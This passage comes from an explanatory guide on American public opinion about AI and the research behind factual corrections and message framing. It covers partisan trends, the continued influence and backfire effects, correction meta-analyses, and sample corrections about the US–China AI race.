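Countries show a similar pattern. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". But the worried people in those countries may be the ones who avoid AI, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways. Positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive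 on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

The GovAI review found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it overall, but can be more worried about particular risks or uses. Both could be true of young Americans. Most adults under 30 use chatbots, but *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that they are the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

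Young people's worry about AI may come more from fear for their jobs than from chatbots. The share of adults under 30 who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup recorded a rise from 62% to 75% in a single year. But general concern about AI grew at the same time, and fear about jobs may be more a part of that concern than a cause of it.

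More Americans expect AI to cut jobs nationally than worry about their own work. In 2024, Pew found that 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. In early 2025, only 31% of American adults were fairly or very worried that AI would automate their own type of work in their lifetime, according to Dreksler and colleagues. People who expect losses elsewhere but not in their own work are probably relying on what they have heard rather than what they have seen at work.

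### News, incidents and coverage

People usually attribute the jump in concern to ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2025) links the rise between 2021 and 2023 to ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which made AI an inescapable topic in the news. But Pew's December 2022 survey, taken just after the release, found concern at 38%, only a point higher than a year before. If ChatGPT caused the rise, the effect took some months, and in those months the public also met GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Google's Bard.

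Support for regulation was already growing before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Dreksler and colleagues cite a survey in which it rose from 57% of Americans in 2020 to 66% in October 2022.

The events of 2026 had less visible effect. In Quinnipiac's September poll, which followed a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March. People who read about rogue agents may not expect to meet one in their daily lives, so a different question might have picked up a change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll from the same month, describes growing concern. Another possible explanation is that news about AI has less effect once most people are already worried.

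The effect of media coverage is hard to separate from the effect of the events, because most people learn about an AI incident only from the news or from someone who has seen it. To isolate the effect of coverage, a researcher would have to compare people who saw different accounts of the same event, which none of these polls did. Newspaper articles probably reach fewer people than their writers hope. When Battiston and colleagues recontacted some of their respondents about two months later, about 40% said they had read at least one article or blog post on automation or AI.

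### Are the parties moving apart?

An elite cue is a signal from a politician, party or other leader that people use to form an opinion. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that on issues where the parties disagree, voters tend to follow cues from their own party's leaders and give less weight to the arguments. If AI becomes such an issue, corrections will have to compete with party loyalty.

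Pew's repeated question provides the longest record of each party's concern about AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found that Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021, but that the difference had disappeared by 2025. In 2026, Democrats were more worried.

| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
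| Democrats | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| More worried party | Republicans, by 13 points | Democrats, by 1 point | Democrats, by 7 points |

The parties have therefore moved apart since 2025, but the gap is still smaller than in 2023, when their relative positions were reversed.

Democrats and Republicans differ more on other questions. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov found in September 2026 that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious". A single poll can show a division but not whether it is growing. A poll reported by The Washington Times (2026) tracked one gap over time, finding that OpenAI's reputation was 1 point better among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points better in 2026.

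Democrats and Republicans still agree on some aims for AI policy. Similar shares of both told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans also told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the AP-NORC poll, the parties differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries, so the claim about an AI race may be one of the first parts of the AI debate to become partisan.

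Neither party has yet won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted by ScienceBlog, said of the Annenberg results that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do".

### A cue that most Republicans haven't followed

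Republican voters do not simply take their beliefs about the AI race from their party's leader. President Trump has said that the United States leads the world in AI, but in June 2026 only 17% of Republicans and people who lean towards the party told Pew Research Center that the United States was more advanced than China. A larger share said China was more advanced.

Republicans were still nearly twice as likely as Democrats (9%) to say the United States was ahead. The president's claim may have persuaded a few Republicans. But men were also much more likely than women to say the United States was ahead (18% to 7%), and a larger share of Republican voters are men, so gender may explain part of the difference between the parties.

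The low figure suggests that a leader's claim alone doesn't determine what supporters believe about a factual question. It doesn't show that elite cues have no effect on opinion about AI, because many Republicans may never have heard the president make the claim. Those who follow politics closely will also have heard leading Republicans warn that China could win, which listeners could easily take to mean that China is winning.

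Party is more likely to influence people's trust in regulators. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats, 54%, trusted the European Union to do so. Some of these answers probably reflect opinions of the people in charge in Washington more than opinions of AI rules. Republicans' concern about AI fell after 2023, perhaps for a similar reason. They may have adopted their leaders' enthusiasm for AI or felt safer with their own party in power.

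### What a trend can't show

Researchers can't identify a cause from any of these series, because everyone in the country lived through the same events. There was no comparison group that went through 2023 without ChatGPT, the news coverage or the politicians' speeches. The jump in concern shows that something in those months worried people, but researchers can't tell from the survey how much each event contributed.

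The members of a group also change. About a twelfth of the people aged 18 to 29 leave that group every year, and younger people replace them. Concern in the group rose by 8 points between 2025 and 2026. Replacement could explain all of that rise only if nearly every newcomer was worried and hardly anyone who left was, so many young people must have changed their minds. Replacement could explain more of the change over five years, since more than a third of today's under-30s were not yet adults when Pew first asked its question. Researchers could separate the two kinds of change by interviewing the same people every year, but they would need an experiment to find out why a person's opinion changed.

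### An experiment with politicians' statements

Battiston and colleagues ran one in October and early November 2024, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They wanted to know why parties had made so little of AI when voters were so worried about it. They randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement at all:

- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI.
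- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy.

Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the change each statement produced, in percentage points.

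| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The statements moved opinion about policy in the expected directions, but none of them made people more willing to act. The balanced statement raised demand for intervention but lowered willingness to sign by 3.5 points. All of these effects are small. The largest is about 0.14 standard deviations, and the drop in willingness to sign is about 0.07.

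According to the paper's subtitle, politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". The optimistic and balanced statements did reduce willingness to sign a petition, but the pessimistic one, which is closest to what worried voters already believe, had no significant effect. Willingness is also a weak measure of action. Only about 3% of the sample went on to sign a petition, and the researchers couldn't tell which statement those people had read.

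The fall in willingness to sign came from people with no clear opinion about AI and jobs. The statements mostly weakened the views of people who had one. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the other two raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists. Battiston and colleagues conclude that this kind of talk doesn't polarise the public over AI as it has over other issues, which would give parties little reason to campaign on it.

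That conclusion may not hold in a real campaign. The invented politician had no party, so American readers couldn't accept or reject the statement out of loyalty. The experiment therefore tested the arguments a politician might make more than it tested elite cues. Participants also had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, which required far more attention than most voters give a speech.

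In a follow-up about two months later, the groups also no longer differed in their demand for intervention or in their support for any particular policy. Only 2,991 people took part, and in the meantime Trump had won the US election and the German government had fallen, so the follow-up could have missed a small lasting effect.

A direct test of elite cues would vary the politician's party. Random groups of Americans would read the same statement from a Republican, a Democrat, or a politician with no party given. If Republicans and Democrats reacted differently depending on the party label, the label would be the cause.

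## Writing a factual correction

A false claim can keep shaping people's reasoning after they have accepted its correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. For example, a reader might accept that American companies make the most capable AI models, and a month later remember reading this but still explain a new law on chips by saying that China has overtaken the United States. Researchers have found this effect repeatedly. They have struggled to reproduce the backfire effect, in which a correction leaves people more convinced of the false claim, though writers often worry about it more.

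### A fire in a warehouse

In one of their classic experiments at the University of Michigan, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1993, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*) gave 61 students 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. The fourth message said that a short circuit in a closet had caused the fire, and the fifth said that the closet had held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Later messages described oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. In one version, the eleventh message said that the closet had actually been empty.

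After a ten-minute distraction, the students answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. A coder who didn't know which version each student had read counted the answers that fitted the story of carelessly stored paint and gas. Students who had read the retraction gave an average of 3.40 such answers, compared with 3.88 for students who never saw a retraction, and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet 80% of those who had read the retraction could recall it.

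Another group read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas, and that the closet was empty from the start. They remembered the shop's stock just as well but gave only 1.13 answers of this kind on average, so having paint and gas in mind was not enough to produce the effect. The false claim lasted because it explained the oily smoke and explosions, for which the students had no other cause.

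In a second experiment, with 81 students, some read straight after the retraction that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums.

| What the students read | Answers that fit paint and gas | Answers that fit arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no retraction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
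| Paint and gas, then "empty" plus signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The denial alone had almost no effect. Adding a new cause brought the first count close to that of students who had never read about paint in the closet. But students given the new cause still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as everyone else who had read about them. The new cause changed how they explained the fire, but they still remembered the old story.

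In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) also found that simply denying an error immediately worked no better than denying it later.

The students' stubbornness may have been partly sensible. An empty closet doesn't produce oily smoke and explosions, so a careful reader might have suspected that the police's correction was wrong. A denial that leaves the evidence unexplained is harder to believe, which is another reason to supply a replacement explanation.

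### How much corrections achieve

*Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis by the psychologist Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues, averaged 52 effects from experiments with 6,878 people. Corrections reduced false beliefs by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, a very large effect. But the false belief that remained after correction was also large, at 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, a typical correction would lower belief by about 30 points and leave it 19 to 27 points too high.

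Corrections will probably do less to change a real political belief than they did in the warehouse experiments. Students in those experiments learned about the fire and its supposed cause within minutes of each other, whereas someone who thinks China is ahead may have heard it for years. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 65 studies, Walter and Murphy found that corrections had a moderate average effect (a correlation of 0.35, or about 0.75 standard deviations) and that political errors were harder to correct than errors about health. In a 2020 meta-analysis of fact-checks, Walter and colleagues concluded that the effects became negligible as studies came closer to real conditions.

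Some evidence is more encouraging. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), cites fact-checks that worked in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It also reports mixed evidence on whether health errors are easier to correct than political ones.

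### The average that came out near zero

In a 2023 meta-analysis, Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science "were, on average, not successful". After they fixed some coding errors, the average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. The interval includes zero, so the result looks like evidence that corrections don't work.

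The problem is that the average combines two kinds of effect. Some effects measured how far a correction reduced a false belief. Others measured how much of the false belief remained, and Chan and Albarracín gave these a minus sign before averaging. Suppose people who have never heard a false claim rate their belief in it at 20 out of 100, and people who have heard it rate theirs at 60. The table shows the results of this method for three different corrections.

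| Belief after the correction | Reduction in belief | What remains, with a minus sign | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +30 | −10 | +10 |
| 40 | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| 50 | +10 | −30 | −10 |

If a false claim raises belief by 40 points, a correction that lowers it by 20 scores zero. A correction that lowers it by only 10 gets a negative score, which Chan and Albarracín say would signal a backfire, even though the correction reduced belief.

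In *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Simmons (2025) illustrated the problem with this pooling using a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect. Simmons separated the two kinds of effect in the same data and found that corrections reduced false beliefs by 0.48 standard deviations, while 0.39 persisted. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (October 2025) made the same diagnosis in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* and called the pooling inappropriate.

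In their published reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the method. Only 28% of the experiments measured both a reduction and a remainder, so they combined the two measures to use all the data. Their main aim was to learn when corrections work better or worse, not to estimate an average. They also found signs of publication bias in both directions. Researchers who study corrections seem to leave failures unpublished, and researchers who study persistence seem to leave out cases where little persisted. When Chan and Albarracín combined the effects, the two biases largely offset each other.

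The two sides also disagree about how other researchers have read the result. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 citing papers that used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect on false beliefs about science. Chan and Albarracín checked the same 52 and agreed about only six. But in one of the papers, from 2025, Albarracín and a co-author wrote that the effect of the correction "did not achieve statistical significance".

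Butler and colleagues and Simmons have the better case. A reader who asks whether corrections work wants to know whether they reduce false beliefs, and the pooled average doesn't answer that, even if two biases offset each other. In their reply, Chan and Albarracín put the reduction at 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50, and say they never suggested that corrections had no effect.

An effect of 0.39 is far smaller than the 2017 figures, and if studies of failed corrections go unpublished, even 0.39 is too high. Simmons warns against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the studies behind them differ so much. A writer should therefore expect a correction to help, but not promise an editor a particular number of points.

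The two camps agree on more than the exchange suggests. Albarracín and one of the critics, Briony Swire-Thompson, both helped write the American Psychological Association's statement, which appeared two weeks after Butler and colleagues published their criticism. The statement says that debunking generally reduces misperceptions but does not eliminate them.

### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

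The fear of backfires comes largely from the paper *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In the autumn of 2005, Nyhan and Reifler had 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article about a campaign speech in which George W. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some versions also described the Duelfer Report, which found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the US invasion. All the students then rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement with the claim that Iraq had such weapons and hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

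Nyhan and Reifler expected the correction to affect liberals and conservatives differently, so they fitted this equation:

agreement = b0 + b1 × correction + b2 × ideology + b3 × correction × ideology + b4 × knowledge

"Correction" is 1 for people who read the correction and 0 for everyone else, and "ideology" runs from −3 (strongly liberal) to 3 (strongly conservative). Reading the correction therefore changes a person's agreement by b1 + b3 × ideology. With invented values of −0.2 for b1 and 0.3 for b3, the correction would lower a strong liberal's agreement by 1.1 points and raise a strong conservative's by 0.7, which would be a backfire.

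*The Washington Post*, quoted in Nyhan's *Corrections research in Washington Post*, reported that 34% of conservatives who saw only the administration's claims believed that Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons. Among conservatives who also saw the refutation, 64% believed that Iraq had the weapons. But only a quarter of the students were right of centre, so each percentage probably describes fewer than 20 people. The statement they rated may also have raised the second figure, because Bush supporters who had just learned that inspectors found no weapons needed an explanation, and the statement offered one.

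The result did not hold up well. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a second version in 2006, conservatives as a whole showed no backfire. It appeared only among those who called Iraq the country's most important problem. The political scientists Wood and Porter then ran five experiments with more than 10,000 people, correcting false claims on 52 issues they had chosen as likely to trigger a backfire. None of the corrections backfired. Haglin repeated a vaccine study by Nyhan and Reifler with the same methods and wording, and also found no backfire.

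Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer reviewed these studies in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020) and concluded that backfires are "not a robust empirical phenomenon". They suspect that poor measurement produced many of them. Studies that measured belief with a single question reported a backfire 37% of the time, compared with 8% for studies that used several. One question gives a noisy measure of belief, and in small subgroups that noise can easily look like a change of mind.

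Another problem with before-and-after studies is regression to the mean. Someone who rates a false claim at 1 out of 10 may do so partly by chance, and will then tend to give a higher rating the second time, whatever they read in between. In a study of 315 adults, the people with the most favourable views of vaccines seemed to become less favourable after a correction about autism. The researchers attributed this to regression to the mean.

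Nyhan now agrees with the critics. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he reports that only two of the five original experiments found a backfire effect, and he calls such effects "extremely rare in practice". He also shows how journalists exaggerated the finding. ABC News told its audience that people either ignore or twist facts that contradict their beliefs, which the experiments had not shown.

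### Repeating the false claim

Another version of the fear is that repeating a false claim to correct it makes the claim more familiar and therefore more believable. The idea goes back to an unpublished study in which people who read a flyer of myths and facts about flu vaccine became less favourable to vaccination. Repetition does make a false claim more believable when nobody corrects it, a well-established finding that psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

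Repeating a false claim while correcting it seems harmless. A meta-analysis of ten studies, which Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite, found no significant difference between corrections that repeated the claim and those that didn't. Some later experiments found that repeating it just before the correction helped, perhaps because readers notice the conflict. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes an attempt to reproduce an earlier backfire with better measures and a one-week delay. The backfire did not recur, even with bare lists of myths labelled as myths, the format most likely to cause it.

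A correction could also introduce a false claim to people who had never heard it, who might include some of the third of Americans with no opinion on which country leads in AI. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* tested this with unfamiliar claims. The first experiment found a backfire effect, but the three experiments together gave good evidence against it.

*The Debunking Handbook 2020* therefore advises communicators not to withhold a correction for fear that it will backfire. Milder failures are much more common. Most corrections remove only part of a false belief, their effect fades, and people who accept the new fact may keep the same opinion about policy. In the 2017 meta-analysis, corrections also worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the false claim.

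### From warehouses to AI

No published experiment seems to have tested how correcting a belief about the AI race affects what people believe. Battiston and colleagues tested politicians' statements about AI and jobs, and America's New Majority Project raised the prospect of China leading in AI but didn't correct any beliefs. The advice below therefore relies on studies of corrections about fires, vaccines and wars, and there are reasons to think AI differs from all of these.

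Because facts about AI change quickly, a correction about which model is best can become false within weeks, whereas the correction that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction has stayed true. Readers who learn in May that China is well behind, then see headlines in July about a Chinese breakthrough, may trust the next correction less. The classic experiments on corrections can't show whether this happens, because the facts in their stories didn't change again after the correction.

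People may also resist corrections about AI less. Nyhan and Reifler chose subjects on which Americans were already divided by party, whereas opinion about AI is less settled and less partisan. Many Americans would also be glad to hear that their country leads, and in three of Nyhan and Reifler's five experiments, corrections worked best on people who found them politically congenial. But someone who has spent years warning that China is winning may find the same news unwelcome, and Chinese readers may react differently from American ones.

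People without an opinion are a different case again. A correction simply teaches them something, and they may have little reason to remember it.

### Six steps

1. Turn the belief into a claim that evidence can settle. "China is ahead in AI" is too vague to correct, but "China has the most capable AI models" is false.

2. Open with the fact, its date and its source. The order of myth and fact matters little in experiments, and Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, reach the conclusion in their title. But many people read only the headline, so that is where the fact should go.

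3. State the false claim once and say in the same sentence that it is false.

4. Say briefly why people believe it. This step has the least direct support, and it carries a risk, since corrections work less well on people who have come up with reasons for the false claim. One sentence is enough, and the replacement explanation should follow at once.

5. Explain what the false claim seemed to explain. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* passes on the advice that a replacement should be as relevant and as complex as the error. A belief that fits in six words needs a replacement of a sentence or two, not a lecture on benchmarks.

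6. Admit what is true in the belief and what could change. Accuracy requires this whether or not it persuades anyone.

Researchers disagree about how much detail a correction needs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*, a press release on the 2017 meta-analysis, calls a simple "false" label or a brief explanation "largely ineffective". But Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment in which just tagging claims as false substantially reduced belief in them.

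The disagreement may be partly due to different measures. In the first warehouse experiment, only 13% of all the students blamed the paint and gas when asked directly what was responsible for the fire, yet about 65% referred to them in their answers as if the paint and gas had been there. A "false" tag could change how people rate a claim more than it changes how they reason with it.

The 2017 meta-analysis also found that more detailed corrections were associated with both stronger debunking and greater persistence of the false belief. These are only correlations. Researchers may have written longer corrections for more stubborn errors, or the longer corrections may have repeated more of the false story. Until someone separates these explanations, the safest detail to add is whatever explains the evidence better than the false claim did.

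### A sample correction

The following correction is for American readers in December 2026.

> **American companies still make the most capable AI models**
>
> On December 8, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places in a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that combines the results of many tests. The best Chinese model came twelfth. It is false that China has the most capable models, but the mistake is understandable. In July, a Chinese model called Kimi K3 beat the top American models at building web pages, and one headline said that China had erased America's lead. K3 led only at that skill. Chinese companies make news because they come close with much less computing power, and because several of them let anyone download their models. American companies have stayed ahead in overall ability, and their lead grew in the weeks before the December ranking. China does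 lead in industrial robots, and no single measure shows which country uses AI more. The ranking could change within weeks, after the next big Chinese release.

The headlines about K3 are like the oily smoke in the warehouse, because readers remember them and "China is ahead" explains them well. The third paragraph gives another explanation that fits both the headlines and the ranking. Without it, a reader who remembered the news from July might reasonably conclude that the writer had missed it.

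The correction contains no policy recommendation. One reader may decide that the country's lead leaves time for safety testing, and another that the country must work harder to keep it. Both conclusions are compatible with the facts, and a writer who added one would give readers who favor the other a reason to distrust the ranking.

A social media post has room for much less, but it can still include the fact, the date and the replacement explanation: "American companies hold the top ten places in the December 8 ranking of AI models. Chinese models make headlines because they win at particular skills." Because this version leaves out the robots, the writer has to say "AI models" rather than "AI".

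### A bad version

> **Is China winning the AI race?**
>
> Many people think that China is winning the AI race. It is NOT! Experts agree that Chinese AI is just a cheap copy of ours and that America will stay ahead for years. Anyone who tells you otherwise is trying to scare you.

Someone who scrolls past this headline sees the false claim and no sign that it's wrong. The text repeats the claim and adds only a bare denial, which had almost no effect in the warehouse experiments. It gives no date, source or measure of "winning", so readers can't check it, and a reader who knows about China's robots will think it's wrong.

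"Just a cheap copy" is a bad replacement explanation. Chinese organisations do train models on the answers of American models, but that doesn't account for all their progress, and a reader who has used a good Chinese model has a reason to stop believing the writer. "Will stay ahead for years" presents a forecast as a fact. In the last sentence, the writer accuses people of bad faith, although many who worry about China sincerely believe what they say.

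The main problems with this correction are that it is inaccurate and lacks an explanation. Removing the capital letters and exclamation mark would make it more pleasant to read, but according to van der Linden and colleagues, corrections work about equally well whether their tone is uncivil, friendly or neutral.

### Correcting the opposite error

The same steps work for an error that understates the rivalry. For example, some readers may believe that China never set out to lead the world in AI.

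> **Since 2017, China has had an official plan to lead the world in AI.** The plan, which China's cabinet published on July 20, 2017, set a goal of making China the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The claim that China never had this aim is false. It may sound right to people who have read that China's race to superintelligence is largely an American invention, but that argument is about AI far beyond human ability, while the plan is about leading in research and industry. The plan does not show that China is trying to build superintelligence first, and the public evidence on that is mixed.

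The replacement explanation here separates two claims that are easy to confuse, so a reader can drop only the error about the plan and keep the argument about superintelligence. The main fact will also stay true much longer than a ranking of models, because Beijing will still have published the plan in 2017 even if it later abandons its goal.

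## Choosing a framing

A writer who has every fact right must still decide what to emphasise. American companies make the most capable AI models, China has binding AI rules, and safety work sometimes delays a release. Whichever of these facts comes first will influence what readers think the issue is about, and so will using the word "race". Researchers have tested many messages about the dangers of AI, but only one published experiment, from January 2019, seems to have compared messages about an AI race between the United States and China.

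### Three messages about an arms race

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes the experiment, which was part of a survey of 2,000 Americans. Everyone first read that "leading analysts" believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. One group then went straight to the questions. Each of the other three groups first read a short news article with a different message:

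- **Nationalist:** the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The article quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- **War risk:** the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The article quoted Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity:** the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The article quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

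Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both investing more in military AI and cooperating. The correlation between the answers was only −0.05, so support for one barely predicted support for the other. Among people who favoured cooperation, 29% also favoured more military investment. Many saw no need to choose, like the Americans who told RAND that leadership and oversight both mattered.

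Only the war-risk article clearly changed opinion, by lowering support for military investment. That finding is of limited use to a writer because the comparison group had also read that an arms race was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe therefore tested the effect of adding a message to a race framing, but not of dropping the race framing altogether. Their opening prompt may also explain why the nationalist article had so little effect, since everyone had just read something similar.

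The one clear effect could also be due to chance. The war-risk and common-humanity articles contained the same warning about war, yet only one of them lowered support. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still be statistically significant about a quarter of the time. But with roughly 500 people in each group, the experiment could have missed real effects smaller than about 0.12 standard deviations.

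### What the "27%" measures

GovAI reports that the war-risk article decreased agreement with military investment "by 27%". The sentence gives no unit, and GovAI's appendix has no table of the articles' effects, so readers could interpret the figure in at least three ways. The table uses a hypothetical comparison group in which half agreed with the statement.

| Meaning of "27%" | Share who agree after reading the war-risk article |
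|---|---|
| A fall of 27 percentage points | 23% |
| A fall of 27% in the number who agree | 36.5% |
| A fall of 0.27 points on a five-point answer scale | About 41% |

The figure in the last row assumes that answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The result is most likely in points on the answer scale, because the appendix reports other experiments in the survey that way. The effect would then be small, at a little over 0.2 standard deviations, and reporting a fall of 27 percentage points would make it look three times too large. It is safer to say that the article lowered support without giving a number.

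Zhang and Dafoe also say that people who read the war-risk article were more likely to see the two policies as incompatible. The correlation between the answers was −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the comparison group. With groups of this size, chance could easily produce that difference.

### Nobody seems to have repeated it

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It came out almost four years before ChatGPT and before the US restricted China's access to advanced chips, and no one seems to have published a replication.

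The closest large study deals with China but not specifically with AI. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* describes an experiment in which Americans read real statements about security threats from China, attributed at random to messengers from different parties. The statements increased support for an assertive foreign policy among both Democrats and Republicans, regardless of the messenger's party. The poll by America's New Majority Project also found less support for limits on AI after a prompt about China. Warnings about China can therefore probably change opinion, even though Zhang and Dafoe's nationalist article did not.

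*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* tested, in a much smaller study, whether talk of conflict makes people give up on cooperation. 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of the forum LessWrong estimated the chances of four kinds of US–China cooperation. About half first imagined being the American president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. With about 21 people in each group, a difference would have to be at least roughly 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The participants were also unusually interested in AI, and they estimated whether cooperation would happen, not whether they wanted it.

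### Jobs, children and extinction

A writer who would rather emphasise danger than rivalry has to decide which danger. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and the "existential risk" that AI could wipe out humanity. They compared all 18 in a test on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025.

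Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. A message scores zero if people pick it as the most compelling and the least compelling equally often.

Jobs had the highest average score, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often chose the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Much of the poor result for mental health came from a single message about a chatbot therapist, and the theme's average was zero without it.

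The Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, the organisations behind the study, are campaigning for AI regulation. In its summary, the Centre for Future Generations says that their strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". The ranking also supports the paper's argument that people avoid thinking about death and respond better to dangers they can relate to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for this explanation in the case of AI.

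Choosing between messages also doesn't show how much any of them would change someone's mind. A woman who would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages on the screen still has to call one of them the least compelling. The study also didn't include a group that saw no messages. In the focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and they often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The most popular theme may therefore be a weak way to get people to contact a politician.

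None of the six themes was competition with China, so the study can't show whether a message about jobs would make the race claim less persuasive.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics of warnings about extinction think they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a comparison group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep them consistent.

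In the first and third experiments, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. People still considered present harms more likely.

The title slightly overstates the results. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines lowered ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests. The third, larger experiment found an increase of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make readers stop caring about present harms. Some critics worry instead about how legislators or journalists divide their time, which ratings by the public can't settle.

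Hoes and Gilardi's results are compatible with the study by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about extinction did poorly. People can find a message about extinction less compelling than one about their jobs and still become more worried about extinction.

### Sentences and whole articles

Longer messages seem to have larger effects. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman et al., 2021), people read a single sentence presenting AI as either social progress or a Pandora's box. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% among people who read neither. Pictures, including menacing robots from films, had no effect by themselves.

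In May 2024, another team gave Americans mock news articles of just over 400 words. One described how AI could improve health care, jobs, public safety and education. The other described the risks in the same areas. The table shows how much readers' average answers on seven-point scales differed from those of people who read only a short definition of AI.

| Question | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
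|---|---|---|
| Will AI have good effects on jobs, health and daily life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do you support further development of AI? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
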